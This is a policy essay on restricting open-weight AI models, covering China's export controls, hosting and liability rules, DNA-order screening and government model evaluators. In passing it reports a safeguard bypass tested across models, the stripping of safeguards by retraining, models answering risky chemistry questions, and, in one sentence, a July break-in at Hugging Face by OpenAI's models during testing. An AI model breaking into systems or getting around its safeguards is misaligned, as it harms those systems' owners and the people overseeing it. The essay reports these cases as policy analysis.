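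In six months, defenders can do a lot to prevent hacking. Software makers with early access can use the withheld model to look for flaws in their own code before attackers have anything like it. R Street's *Model Panic* notes that Anthropic's Mythos found hundreds of vulnerabilities in the Firefox browser and decades-old flaws in other widely used software.

A repair only protects people who have installed it, though. According to Epoch AI's *Open-weight models*, the open-weight GLM-5.3 used public Firefox security fixes that had not yet reached users to build working attacks on six releases, for roughly $1,000 each. The fixes revealed where the flaws were. Defenders therefore need to use some of the extra time to get updates out faster and replace old systems that nobody updates.

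Gaining six months helps much less against a biological attack if, as Amodei fears, a defence would take years to organise. Avoiding an attack for those six months would still be worth something.

R Street asks whether restricting one provider controls a capability or only determines who can use it easily. The restriction keeps the capability from most attackers until an equal model appears abroad, and after that it only makes the capability less convenient to use. If older models can already do the dangerous thing, as Anthropic found when it tested the June bypass on other models, the restriction achieves almost nothing, even at first.

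### Will China keep publishing?

The length of the delay depends largely on the Chinese government. At the World AI Conference in Shanghai in July 2026, President Xi Jinping called on countries to "encourage open source and openness". Some observers concluded from this that China would keep publishing regardless of the risks.

In *Will China Crack Down on Open-Weight Models?*, Webster (2026) argues that they read too much into one line about openness in Xi's speech. The second of the speech's four points was to "ensure security and controllability", and Xi ended by asking for better measures against loss of control. The phrase about openness comes from a 2017 government plan, which predates modern chatbots. China's 2023 regulation on generative AI also gives development and security equal emphasis. Webster concludes that the government wants both and hasn't decided how to balance them.

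The 2023 regulation, which led to the registration system for public AI services, gives officials much control over what chatbots tell people in China but does little about foreigners who download the weights. Webster is certain that the government could stop Chinese companies from publishing weights, by legal or other means. It allowed the release of DeepSeek V4, GLM-5.2 and Kimi K3, so officials presumably thought the risk was acceptable.

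They have good reasons to want these releases. A free model attracts investors, talented staff and customers for Chinese cloud services. Other people can also run it on their own chips, which matters to companies that struggle to get enough chips for both training and serving users. *Beijing Signals Tiered Governance of Open-Weight Models* (Cheung and Wang, 2026) adds that open models give Chinese chipmakers something to optimise their hardware for.

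Webster doubts that fear of dissidents will change officials' minds, because going online in China already involves several layers of identity checks and surveillance. A cyberattack on Chinese interests, carried out with a Chinese model, seems more likely to change them.

There were already signs of a change in July, when China's Commerce Ministry met Alibaba, ByteDance and Z.ai to discuss limiting foreign access to their most advanced models. The options included barring public release, according to a Reuters report cited by CNAS (2026), an American think tank. RANE's *Beijing Explores Potential Export Restrictions on Advanced AI Models* (2026) reports that the limits could cover open-weight as well as closed models. In August, Cheung and Wang described an emerging three-tier system in which developers could publish basic models freely, frontier models would face a security review, and the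 most sensitive models would stay in China.

On 16 October China's government proposed export controls on 23 AI technologies. According to AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026), the draft covers deploying models abroad if they contain restricted technology, but not access through a website, app or API. It exempts technology that is already public and simplifies licensing for open-source exports. Global Times' *China adds 40 technologies in AI, biomedicine and PV for export controls* (2026) reports an outright ban on exporting the core technology of large models trained on key sensitive national data. EconoTimes' *China Proposes AI Cyber Export Controls as GLM-5.3 Weights Go Public* (2026) reports that the draft would also prohibit exports of technology for generating malicious code and restrict exports of technology for finding vulnerabilities.

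China's draft would not restrict hosted models, but it could let officials block the publication of weights, because they could refuse even a simplified licence. American policy is nearly the reverse. In June the United States restricted access to a hosted model, while its export rules generally do not restrict published weights.

China's proposed export controls have not stopped releases so far. Moonshot published Kimi K3.1 Pro on 4 November, while the public consultation was still open, even though the model is very good at exploiting software flaws. Its successors might need a licence if officials apply the final rules strictly. DIGITIMES's *China's proposed AI export controls target top-ranked foundation models, advanced agents* (2026) suggests that officials are targeting the best models. The evidence suggests that China is more likely to review its strongest models than to end open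 publishing. Such a review would lengthen the delay that an American restriction creates, but Washington would have no say in when it started or stopped.

### Does a restriction push use out of sight?

Some critics think restrictions can make matters worse. Gomes, who advises the government of Brazil's Federal District, argues that people who lose access to open models will get AI through unofficial channels or from providers that Western regulators cannot supervise, which would move the risk to places where it is harder to see.

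Gomes offers two main pieces of evidence. American prosecutors broke up a network that had smuggled at least $160 million worth of Nvidia chips between October 2024 and May 2025. In a 2025 survey of 302 cybersecurity leaders by the research firm Gartner, 69 percent said their organisations suspected or had evidence that employees were using prohibited public AI tools.

Chip smuggling and the Gartner survey both show people evading rules, but neither involves a ban on an open-weight model. Smuggling shows that some buyers will break the law to get chips. Applying this to models is an analogy, and it understates how easy evasion would be, since a file is far easier to smuggle than a server. The Gartner survey is about workplace rules, includes use that was only suspected, and didn't measure whether the forbidden use did any harm. There is therefore decent evidence that some people would evade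 a ban, but the claim that the overall risk would rise is mostly reasoning.

How much visibility a government would lose from a ban depends on how people use the model now. Nobody monitors a person who runs a model at home, so the government would lose very little if that person switched from Hugging Face to a file-sharing network. It would lose more if a business moved from an American cloud company, which keeps customer records, to a foreign one that doesn't cooperate. But another business might switch to a closed hosted model, which would make its use easier to monitor.

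Gomes accepts part of this. The argument is against restriction "without governed alternatives", and Gomes expects more users to stay on monitored cloud services if a government pairs its limits with cheap access to them. That seems right for ordinary users. An attacker who wants to avoid monitoring would ignore the offer, and Gomes concedes that some people would.

### What would be lost, and what could outweigh it

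A restriction would also reduce the benefits of openness, starting with competition. The World Economic Forum's *Open-weight AI turns rented access into owned infrastructure* (2026) reports that three companies account for about 88 percent of American businesses' API use. Without open models, those companies would find it easier to raise prices or withdraw a product that customers rely on. An employee of Reflection, which develops open models, wrote the article, but the concern is reasonable.

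A restriction would also hurt researchers, because some safety research, including part of AISI's work on making models easier to understand, needs access to a model's weights. Organisations that handle confidential records would have fewer ways to use AI without sending those records to another company.

Privacy is worth most to people whose government may punish them for what they ask. A journalist under an authoritarian government could run an open model without leaving a record on anyone's server. The protection is limited, because many of these models are Chinese and, according to Webster, come with some political discipline built in. The police can also trace what the journalist posts online. A restriction on open models would barely affect authoritarian governments. Anthropic argues that the most dangerous model may be one that China trains in secret and gives only to its army.

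Much of the harm from a restriction would fall on other countries. A study that Gomes cites found that only 30 countries have public cloud data centres with AI chips, and that the United States and China together have almost as many of these cloud regions as all other countries combined. Many governments therefore start from a model that someone else trained. *Open Weights and Sovereign AI* draws on an index of 139 government-backed AI projects outside the United States and China, 50 of which aim to build language models. Of the 40 language model projects that disclose their method, 23 use an existing open-weight model for at least some of their work.

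If American open models disappeared, these projects could rely more on Chinese ones or rent closed models from American companies, which Washington can switch off, as it did in June. The Chinese supply may not last either. CNAS's *A Closing Door on Open Weights?* (October 2026) says Beijing's draft controls might mark a shift away from its long support for open weights. CFG's *Towards European open digital ecosystems* warns that Europe would only swap one dependency for another if it adopted Chinese models uncritically. Still, a country that has already downloaded a model's weights is in a better position than one that depends on a hosted service, because it can keep using the model even if nobody publishes a successor.

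These costs may be worth accepting because one severe attack could outweigh all of them. Suppose that six months of open access to a model is worth $10 billion more to its users than the alternatives, and that the model might help somebody start an epidemic that costs $10 trillion. Withholding the model for six months is worthwhile if that lowers the chance of the epidemic by more than 0.1 percentage points.

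Nobody can measure a probability that small, so people who agree on everything else can still disagree about the answer. But the benefits of openness will usually outweigh a limited and repairable danger, such as better spam, while even a small reduction in risk could justify a long delay for a model that gives amateurs real help with a biological weapon.

Once an equal Chinese model is available to download, withholding the American one prevents almost no misuse, but most users also lose little, because they can switch to the Chinese model. Brookings' *Why open-weight models are crucial for American AI leadership* (2026) warns that rules penalising open models would hand leadership in them to other countries. That is a serious objection to blocking a model like Ergo. It is a weaker objection to withholding a dangerous model that is months ahead of anything people can download, because the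 country withholding it is already in the lead.

### Could the United States and China agree?

An agreement between the United States and China would cover most of the problem, because every release since the start of 2024 in Lambert's list came from an American or a Chinese company. If both governments blocked the release of the same kind of model, attackers would have to wait for a developer in a third country to release one, and few other countries have the chips to train such a model.

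The US and Chinese governments have started talking about AI. Officials discussed it during trade consultations in September 2026, according to China Daily's *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues* (2026). During Xi's state visit to Washington later that month, the two sides agreed to hold a regular dialogue on AI's risks and benefits and to set up a channel for reporting AI incidents. They couldn't agree on what to call the dialogue. It is the "Super Intelligence" dialogue in the White House statement and the AI dialogue in the Chinese one, both quoted in ChinaTechNews' *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026).

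*Before the first AI crisis* (Kelly, Mishra and Murphy, 2026) reports that the summit ended without a formal agreement on AI. Neither government's description of the dialogue mentions open weights or a limit on any kind of model. The next exchange was due in November, and on 11 November the Russian state outlet Sputnik reported that Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent had said the dialogue had been launched (*US, China Launch New AI Dialogue*, 2026). A channel for reporting incidents could help if a Chinese model attacked American systems by accident, but each side would learn only what the other chose to report.

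Any limit would also need a way to check compliance. Gomes proposes an institution similar to the International Atomic Energy Agency, whose inspectors verify what countries do with their nuclear material. Chips would report what they were computing and inspectors would check the reports, though such chips are still prototypes. The comparison with nuclear material works fairly well for chips, which inspectors can count, but badly for weights, because a country could show inspectors one copy and keep another.

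A mutual promise not to publish certain models would be easier to verify than a promise not to train them, because either side could download a suspicious published model and test it. But by then everyone else could have it too, so the check could deter a breach but not undo one. A government could also leak a model anonymously and blame thieves. Neither side would learn anything about models that the other kept secret.

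The two countries could start with a more modest rule that requires developers to host a strong model for a fixed period, say 60 days, before publishing its weights. The hosting date and the release date would both be public, so neither government would need inspectors. Moonshot planned to wait 11 days before publishing Kimi K3's weights, which would have fallen well short of the requirement.

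## What can still be controlled once anyone can download a model?

Governments cannot recall an open-weight model once people have downloaded it, but they can still control some of what people need to do harm with it. They can regulate businesses that build on the model, since these have addresses and customers. They can also control access to DNA, which a person who wants to make a virus needs in addition to the model's advice.

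### Controls on running models

Renting the eight H100s that run one copy of a trillion-weight model attracts no attention. Running a hundred copies takes 800 H100s, which rent for about $2,200 an hour in total and slightly exceed the threshold for significant computing power in the November rule on overseas data centres. Each copy can handle many requests at once, so a customer that size could attack many companies in parallel. A cloud company would notice such a customer and, if it ran know-your-customer checks, could give the police the customer's name.

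Controls on rented chips work best against harm that grows with the volume of a model's output. They do little about harm that takes only a few good answers, such as help with a pathogen. They also do little about scams, because a model small enough to run on a laptop can write a convincing email.

*Beyond Training* classifies 20 controls on how models are run by how soon a government could use them. Its author, Samar Ansari of the University of Chester, reviewed the public documentation of Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Amazon to see what their services already do.

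| When | Controls | Examples | Why |
|---|---|---|---|
| Now | 15 | Usage records for each request, account identity, rate limits, output filters, off-switches | Large providers already run commercial versions |
| In 2–3 years | 2 | Secure hardware that confirms which model is running; logs of which parts of a model are active, which hint at the kind of work | The technology exists, but providers don't offer it with their models |
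| In 5–10 years | 2 | Mathematical proof that a particular model produced an answer; a certificate attached to every answer | The proofs take far too much computing for large models, and nobody sells the certificates |
| Speculative | 1 | Energy records for each request | No provider offers them, and there is little research |

Many controls are ready now because companies built them for their own purposes. Companies count tokens to bill customers, and they limit request rates so that one customer can't overload the servers. But "ready now" means only that a commercial version exists. Safety test reports count as ready, for example, although outsiders often can't verify that the developer ran the test as described.

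The ratings also depend on who is trying to get around the control. Ansari judged 13 of the 20 controls adequate against an unskilled user of a hosted service, but only three against a user with a state's resources. None was adequate against a state that runs the model on its own servers. Ansari still gives rate limits partial credit in that case, reasoning that the state would need a commercial platform to reach commercial scale. That seems generous, since a state with its own data centre may never need a commercial platform.

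Retraining an open model can remove the safeguards in its weights, but a company that hosts the model can still run separate filters, limit which tools the model can use, and close accounts. A government could therefore recover some control by requiring hosts to keep these protections in place. The requirement would affect people who pay for a ready-made service, but not those who load the model themselves.

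### Rules on use

Wang and Barocas (2025), in *Distinguishing Predictive and Generative AI in Regulation*, argue that a generative model is a poor target for regulation because people can use it for almost anything. The same model can write a children's story and screen job applicants, and the two uses raise different problems. These uses mostly share technical features, such as the model's size, which is a poor guide to the harm it might do. Wang and Barocas would rather regulate particular uses and their effects.

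Rules on use apply however a company got its model. A bank that lets a model reject loan applicants must obey the laws against discrimination in lending, whether it rents the model or downloads it. The EU AI Act also requires organisations that use AI in sensitive areas such as hiring and credit to follow the provider's instructions, put a competent person in charge of oversight and keep the system's logs. These duties were due to start in August 2026, but in November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing them until as late as December 2027.

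Rules on use can also prevent accidents. *Responsibility follows control*, an essay on dri.es by the founder of the website software Drupal, points out that a model can write a command to delete a database, but the command runs only if somebody gave the software permission. A government could require businesses to limit what their AI agents can do, keep records, and have a person approve risky actions. The essay compares this to road safety, where carmakers certify their cars, drivers need a licence, and bars can lose their liquor licences.

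The comparison works well for businesses, because a regulator knows where they are, they have money to lose, and an unhappy employee may report them. An anonymous attacker has no licence to lose and won't set up an approval step.

The remaining control is criminal law. Hacking, fraud and making biological weapons are crimes whatever tools people use, so legislators may not need many new offences. But offenders may be hard to find if they ran the model without leaving a log, and they may live in a country that won't extradite them. *Deterrence by Resilience* (Sherwood-Randall, McQuade and colleagues, 2026) treats attribution, or establishing who was behind a biological attack, as a deterrent in its own right. Attribution can deter people who care about being caught, but probably not someone who expects to die in the attack.

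### Who pays when a modified model causes harm?

The European Union's revised Product Liability Directive treats software, including AI systems, as a product, and applies to products that reach the market after 9 December 2026. An injured person has to prove that the product was defective and that the defect caused the harm, but not that the manufacturer was careless. The directive covers death, injury, and damage to private property and data. It doesn't cover a company's own losses, so a firm that loses a week's business to ransomware would have to sue under other laws.

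The directive exempts free and open-source software developed or supplied outside a commercial activity. If volunteers publish a model and a company builds it into a product, an injured customer can sue the company, but not the volunteers, over a defect in the model. Software counts as commercial if the supplier charges for it, or provides it in exchange for personal data that the supplier uses for more than security or compatibility.

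It is less clear how the directive applies to a company like Moonshot, which gives away its weights but earns money by hosting the same model. Its release looks commercial, and a licence that makes large hosts negotiate a separate agreement may not count as open source. Courts will also have to decide whether weights on their own are software. The preamble says that information is not a product, and gives source code alone as an example.

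Anyone who substantially modifies a product outside the original manufacturer's control and then supplies it to others counts as its manufacturer. If a company fine-tunes an open model into a medical chatbot and removes the model's warnings, and the chatbot recommends a dangerous dose, the patient could sue that company. The original developer could defend itself by showing that the defect probably didn't exist when it published the model.

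Critics of developer liability object that making developers pay for later modifications would end open release. Developers can't control what others do with published weights, so insurers would have little basis for setting premiums, and the only safe choice would be to keep the model private. In his essay, Drupal's founder makes a similar point about ordinary software, arguing that the Drupal project isn't responsible for a fraudulent website just because the site runs on Drupal.

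This is a strong objection to a law that would make the original developer pay for everything anyone does with a modified copy. It is weaker against the European directive, which puts much of the responsibility on whoever made the change. The SAFE AI draft in the US Congress would let the courts decide who is responsible.

But developers know that some users will remove a model's safeguards within minutes, so blaming whoever changed the model is only a partial defence. A compromise would be to make a developer liable for dangers that a worst-case test would have revealed before publication, but not for abilities that others add later with substantial new training. A developer that tested properly could then estimate its liability, though courts would need experts to tell the two apart.

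Liability gives companies a reason to be careful, but as Gomes notes, it doesn't address misuse by people who aren't running a business. A criminal may have no money to pay damages, and an epidemic could cost far more than any AI company is worth.

### Repairing software faster

Fixing a software flaw stops everyone from exploiting it, whatever model they use and wherever they live. The International Center for Law & Economics' *You Can't Export-Control the Future* therefore argues that AI policy should resemble cybersecurity or fraud prevention more than nuclear nonproliferation, and should put more effort into strengthening the systems people use.

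The usual procedure is coordinated disclosure. Whoever finds a flaw reports it privately, and the software's maintainers prepare a fix and announce the flaw only when users can install the fix. Users then need to install it quickly, because attackers can learn from the fix, as the GLM-5.3 attacks on Firefox showed.

Governments can help by making companies report and fix security flaws faster. Since September 2026, the EU's Cyber Resilience Act has required manufacturers to report within 24 hours any flaw that attackers are already exploiting. From December 2027 they must also supply security updates, usually for at least five years after a product goes on sale, but many older devices will never get them.

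The argument for concentrating on defence is persuasive for hacking. It is weaker for scams, which exploit people's trust instead of software flaws, and weakest for biology. The COVID-19 vaccination campaign was the fastest in history, yet poor countries waited more than two years for adequate coverage, according to the Institute for Progress guide *How to Secure the DNA Supply Chain* (2026).

### Screening DNA orders

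Laboratories can send a DNA sequence to a company that will make the DNA for them. In 2002, scientists spent $300,000 to make a poliovirus from synthetic DNA. The same genetic material now costs less than $1,000.

The Institute for Progress and its research partners considered more than 200 other places to intervene, from pipettes to safety cabinets, and found none as promising as DNA orders. A DNA order shows who the buyer is and what they want, while a pipette order gives no clue to how the pipette will be used. There are also relatively few suppliers, with about 200 companies worldwide making DNA long enough for a whole gene. A third of them are in China, a quarter in the United States and 11 percent in the EU.

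During screening, software compares the order with sequences from dangerous pathogens and toxins, and the supplier checks the customer. Under the standards described in *Implementing emerging customer screening standards for nucleic acid synthesis*, suppliers should verify every customer's identity. If the order includes a sequence of concern, they should also establish that the customer is a legitimate user with a legitimate purpose.

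Many suppliers have done this voluntarily for years, but coverage is patchy. Staff at the Institute for Progress had a short fragment of the Ebola virus genome delivered to a shared office, and no one asked them any questions.

On 5 November 2026 the White House issued a stricter policy, 15 months late. Organisations that receive federal money for life sciences research will have to buy synthetic DNA, and the benchtop machines that make it, only from approved suppliers. These suppliers must screen every order of 50 or more nucleotides (the letters of the genetic code), check their customers, report suspicious orders and keep records for at least eight years. The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) will test the screening systems. According to NTI's *New U.S. DNA screening policy covers federal grantees. What about everyone else?*, violators can lose their funding and be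 barred from receiving more for up to five years, and one researcher's violation can count against a whole university.

| Place | Legal position in early December 2026 |
|---|---|
| United States, federally funded buyers | Must use approved suppliers; the policy takes full effect in October 2027 |
| United States, other buyers | No general duty to screen; two bills pending in Congress |
| European Union | Proposed law would require screening, with fines of up to 5 percent of worldwide revenue; adoption expected in 2027 |
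| United Kingdom | Voluntary guidance |
| New Zealand | Bill stalled in a dispute over genetically modified organisms |
| China | No national rule; some large suppliers screen voluntarily |

The positions outside the United States come from Mehta and Hopkins (2026), in *Nucleic acid synthesis screening at an inflection point*. They add that American buyers make 30 to 40 percent of the world's purchases, so American rules can influence foreign suppliers that want to sell to them. Export controls fill part of the gap, because suppliers in more than 50 countries already have to screen orders to comply with them, according to *Creating Enforceable Biosecurity Standards for Nucleic Acid Providers*. But those laws penalise a supplier only for sending dangerous DNA abroad without a licence.

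The biggest gap in the American policy is privately funded research. An estimated 25 percent of American research on human pathogens has no federal funding, according to *A risk-based framework to guide oversight of nucleic acid constructs*. One of the bills before Congress, S. 3741, would close the gap by having the Commerce Department require all gene synthesis companies to screen (Bergeson and Hutton, *Senate Bill Would Establish Federal Biotechnology Security Framework*, 2026). The heads of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Microsoft AI signed an open letter in June calling for such a law, according to FAI's *In Support of Mandatory Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening and Recordkeeping* (2026).

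Biosecurity experts welcomed the November policy but found other weaknesses, according to *美国出台监管合成DNA的新规定* (王, 2026), a Chinese account of reporting by *Science*. Kevin Esvelt of MIT criticised the 50-nucleotide minimum. Gigi Gronvall of Johns Hopkins University noted that the policy doesn't cover benchtop machines already in use, and that scientists can alter DNA without ordering it. NIST has a lot to do quickly and may not get enough money. Mehta and Hopkins expect that people will use AI to design dangerous sequences that aren't on any list.

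The Institute for Progress estimates from a model that raising the share of suppliers that screen from 10 to 20 percent barely helps, because a determined buyer can still find one that doesn't. The benefit grows quickly above 50 or 60 percent, and the institute's target is 80 percent. It compares screening to LoJack, a hidden radio tracker for cars. Thefts fell sharply in American cities where fewer than 2 percent of cars had one, because thieves couldn't tell which cars those were.

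That reasoning depends on secrecy, which the new policy may undermine. CITI Program's *National Policy for Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening* says the government will publish a list of approved suppliers. Universities need the list to follow the policy, but the Institute for Progress had warned in June that public lists show attackers which companies to avoid. A law covering every supplier would largely solve this problem.

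### One person with an unguarded model

Suppose someone with no scientific job downloads an open model, removes its safeguards and asks it for help making a dangerous virus. If they run it on their own hardware, no one checks the request at this stage. If they rent chips, the cloud company has an account and a payment record but probably doesn't know what they asked.

A DNA supplier that screens its orders is the first serious obstacle. It asks for identification, and its software flags the sequence. Staff then ask where the customer works and what the DNA is for, questions that are hard to answer convincingly without a laboratory or an employer. The supplier can refuse the order and tell the police. If it follows the November policy, it reports the flagged order to federal authorities such as the FBI and keeps records that investigators can consult for years.

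A foreign supplier may also need an export licence. A benchtop machine sold under the new policy must not run any job that an approved screening system hasn't authorised. American law also restricts the most dangerous pathogens themselves to registered laboratories and people who have passed a federal security check.

Developing a biological agent for use as a weapon is a crime in the United States even if nobody releases it, so a supplier's report could lead to an arrest before anyone falls ill. If every earlier check failed, doctors and disease monitoring systems would have to spot the outbreak. Early detection would give health officials more time to isolate patients and begin work on a treatment, though it would come too late to prevent the first infections.

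## What do governments need before these controls can work?

In July 2024 the National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA), which advises the US president on telecommunications, reported on models whose weights anyone can download. Its *Policy Approaches* compares three options: restricting the weights, monitoring the models while building the capacity to respond, or leaving open release alone and perhaps subsidising it. NTIA chose the second option because it found the evidence on marginal risk insufficient either to justify restrictions or to rule them out permanently. In *Recommendations*, it also acknowledged that the federal government could not yet monitor many of these risks or respond to them effectively.

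NTIA wanted officials to collect evidence, evaluate it, and then act. For each risk, they would keep at least one early indicator, a threshold for that indicator, and a list of possible responses. These could include limits on model weights and downstream measures such as controls on physical materials. Much of the early warning would come from closed models, because open models tend to reach the same capabilities later.

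NTIA called this interval the "policymaking runway". By 2026 it was between two and ten months, depending on the measure. In that time a government has to notice a new ability, test it, decide what to do and issue an order that will survive in court. NTIA warned that poor monitoring could cost a lot of money without reducing the risk much.

### Three evaluators and their resources

Public bodies in Washington, London and Brussels now collect the kind of evidence NTIA had in mind, with very different means.

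| | US centre (CAISSI) | UK AI Security Institute | EU AI Office |
|---|---|---|---|
| Staff | A small team under an acting director | More than 100 technical staff, plus others | More than 140, with over 40 in the AI safety unit |
| Money | $10 million a year; $28 million requested for fiscal 2027 | £66 million a year | A €9.08 million tender for outside testing help, besides its own staff |
| Computing power | Limited by the budget | Priority access to over £1.5 billion worth of public computing | Partly through contractors |
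| Access to models | By agreement with developers | By agreement, often before release | Compulsory on request since August 2026 |
| Legal powers | None of its own | None of its own | Demand documents, test models, order withdrawal, impose fines |

The American centre opened in 2023 as the AI Safety Institute. In June 2025 Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick turned it into the Center for AI Standards and Innovation. The Department of Commerce's *Statement from U.S. Secretary of Commerce Howard Lutnick* describes the new centre as pro-innovation and pro-science. By October 2026 it had become the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, or CAISSI.

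The US centre for AI safety has had trouble keeping a director. ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026) reports that the government hired a director in April and fired him within days. His replacement resigned after a few months, and the head of the parent institute, NIST, has been filling in. Two former officials said that the White House had recently asked the centre's staff to report informally to one of its offices. Some critics fear that officials will soften findings to suit the industry, while others hope that being closer to the president will bring in money. Both could happen, but outsiders will have little trust in a test result if they suspect that somebody edited it.

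The Institute for Progress (IFP) puts the centre's funds for fiscal 2026 at about $15 million, including a loan from a federal technology fund. It estimates that a limited version of the centre that could run basic tests would need $26 million a year. Doing everything the administration's AI Action Plan asks of it would take $84 million, including $24.6 million for developing tests and standards and $13.7 million for running tests and following the field. Computing comes to 8 percent of the cost of staff and overheads, or under $6 million.

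The administration has asked Congress to raise the centre's budget from $11 million to $28 million (Gates and Szakal, 2026, *NIST Budget Update*). That would pay for roughly the limited version. Representative Jay Obernolte, who sponsors a bill to establish the centre in law, thinks the centre needs close to $100 million a year (FedScoop, *Center for AI Standards and Innovation*).

Funding alone doesn't ensure that an evaluator's results promptly reach the people who need them, even if its work is excellent. IFP notes that the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), which helps defend American power grids and hospitals, still had no access to Anthropic's Mythos weeks after its release.

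The UK's AI Security Institute is the best equipped of the three. Its staff include former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind, and it has more than £15 million to give to outside researchers. But it is a research organisation inside a ministry, with no power to demand access to a model. Developers have mostly been willing to give it access, but its dependence on their cooperation gives it some reason not to offend them.

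The EU's AI Office, by contrast, has the legal powers but few people to use them. Those powers extend even to a model's source code, as Christoph (2026) explains in *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?*. Stan (2026), in *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*, counts 36 people in the unit that evaluates frontier models. The Commission's vice-president for technology, Henna Virkkunen, said there were over 40, according to Pisonero Hernández in *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission’s AI Office*. Politis' *EU Begins Enforcing New AI Act Rules as Commission Expands Staffing* counts 71 people in the two units that enforce the rules on models, with about 40 more posts expected in 2027. Christoph cites a recommendation of at least 160 people by 2030.

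The office buys some of the missing expertise. The Future of Life Institute's *The EU AI Act Newsletter #77* describes a tender in six lots, five of which cover specific dangers such as hacking, manipulation and loss of control. The research organisation FAR.AI leads the group working on chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, and will supply tests and assess frontier models (*FAR.AI Selected to Lead EU AI Act CBRN Risk Consortium*). A panel of 60 independent scientists also advises the office.

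The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August, only three weeks after its powers took effect (Mätzler, *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*). The requests went to more than 30 companies, according to Global Relay's *EU requests leading AI companies to detail security and copyright practices*, so the safety unit has little more than one person for each company. In November the Commission asked OpenAI and Anthropic for more about their recent safety incidents, including how many there had been and whether new models were getting harder to monitor (Uuk, 2026, *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*).

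The office can read the answers, but checking them is harder. An open letter summarised by Uuk (2026) in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #112* points out that the most demanding duties rest on developers' own declarations, and calls for the EU to build the capacity to verify details such as computing use and test results. The Act also has a legal gap. Uuk reports that it generally exempts testing before release, which made it unclear whether the rules covered the July break-in at Hugging Face by OpenAI's models.

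One remedy would be for the EU to use the UK's testers. Christoph reports that an international network that includes the EU, the UK, the US, Japan and South Korea is working on shared evaluation methods. Sharing results would be harder than sharing methods, because a developer that gives the UK institute confidential access to a model may not want the results to reach a regulator that can fine it.

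### What classified testing adds, and what it costs

The executive order of June 2026 put the NSA, not CAISI, in charge of deciding which models have dangerous hacking abilities. There are good reasons to involve an intelligence agency. The NSA knows how foreign states attack networks, and it can test a model on flaws that nobody has made public. Keeping those flaws secret also avoids giving attackers a list of targets.

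The disadvantage is that few people can find a mistake. The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) objects that the NSA's director both helps set the standard and decides which models meet it, and that no qualified outsider checks the standard or the decisions. If the test is too easy or measures the wrong skill, the developer, rival scientists and the public may never find out.

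The Federation proposes that federally funded research centres, such as MIT's Lincoln Laboratory, assess the models. These centres already do classified work, have secure buildings, and don't depend on money from AI developers. The agencies would keep the final decision, and outsiders would still have to take the results on trust. An extra assessor would take up part of a 30-day review, but that seems worthwhile because an error in a classified threshold could affect every later model. The Federation also wants NIST to publish criteria for the "trusted partners" who get early access.

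Some work that used to be public is now secret too. In June the White House reportedly told the American centre to stop publishing its test results for frontier models. The *CAISI Letter* (2026) from Senator Budd's office asks the administration to let publication continue where possible, partly because the centre's public reports on security weaknesses in DeepSeek's models had helped businesses avoid them.

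The centre still published some assessments at first. NIST lists one of the Chinese model GLM-5.2, published a week after the reported instruction, and in July the centre published a joint assessment with the UK of another Chinese model, Kimi K3. A government that publishes the weaknesses of its rivals' models but not those of its own companies' models will have trouble persuading other countries that its tests are neutral. ABC News reports that the centre had stopped publishing its research by November.

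A government can keep a test's questions secret without hiding its method. In October Scale AI released DualChem, the first test it had built with the American centre. It has 600 chemistry questions that could serve good or bad purposes, which Scale keeps private. FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership* (2026) reports that about 30 models answered about half the questions correctly on average, and the best scored roughly 67 percent. Models often recognised that a question could be dangerous but answered it anyway. The researchers had expected the models' willingness to answer to depend on the balance of risk and benefit, but it did not.

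NIST also has a general platform that grades models on data it does not share with developers (Kelley, 2026, *NIST unveils new AI evaluation platform*). This keeps models from memorizing the test, while outsiders can still debate its design. The approach suits chemistry questions better than tests built on stolen plans or unknown software flaws, which probably have to stay classified.

### How a test becomes a decision

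A test that can justify blocking a model needs a set of tasks, a serious attempt to elicit the model's best performance, a threshold, and a margin for error.

Evaluation tasks have to resemble the harm. DualChem tests what a model knows about chemistry, but a score of 67 percent doesn't measure how much further a novice would get with the model than with a search engine. To measure that difference, which researchers call uplift, evaluators have to give the same task to people with and without the model. These trials are slow, so evaluators often rely on question sets and simulated attacks, and then argue about what the scores mean.

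Elicitation means getting the best performance out of a model. The evaluator tries different instructions, gives the model tools, lets it make several attempts and may retrain it. Finding the best combination takes experimentation, according to IFP. Staff also have to read hundreds of pages of the model's working to see whether it found an answer by brute force or failed because the question was faulty.

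The threshold is the score at which the government acts. Scientists can advise on it, but how much risk to accept is a political choice. The margin covers what the test may have missed. A simple rule would let a developer release a model if

measured score + allowance for chance + allowance for better use of the model < danger level

Suppose a model solves 12 of 60 hacking tasks, or 20 percent, and officials have set the danger level at 50 percent. With 60 tasks, chance could plausibly move the result by about 10 points. If the developer will host the model, officials might add another 15 points for tricks users discover, since the developer can test again and tighten the filters. The total is 45 percent, so the model passes.

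If the developer wants to publish the weights, a 15-point allowance is too small, because further training raised Kimi K3's score on Moonshot's own hacking test by 57 points. Adding even half of that gain brings the total to about 58 percent, and the model fails. The danger level and the allowance for hosting are invented, but the example shows how one rule can treat open and hosted models differently without a separate law for each. The drawback is that a margin this wide would also block the release of some models that would never have done any harm.

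### Why a low score can mislead

Kimi K3 finished the UK institute's simulated network attack in one of ten attempts. Ten attempts are too few to estimate its true success rate precisely, so the 95 percent confidence interval runs from about 0.3 percent to 45 percent. If it had failed all ten times, the true rate could still have been as high as 26 percent.

An evaluator would need to see a model fail about 300 times in a row to show with the same confidence that it succeeds less than 1 percent of the time. Even a 1 percent success rate isn't reassuring if an attacker can try many times. With 100 independent attempts, the attacker has a 63 percent chance of succeeding at least once.

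The evaluator's budget also matters. In July the UK institute warned that low-budget tests can understate how well a model hacks, and that results should always be read alongside the computing power used to produce them (MLex's *AI cyber risks may be understated by lower-budget tests, UK institute warns* (2026)). It added that "the most informative evaluations may be expensive". A ransomware gang may be willing to spend far more on one rich victim than a public body spends on one exercise, so IFP's allowance of less than $6 million a year for computing looks modest.

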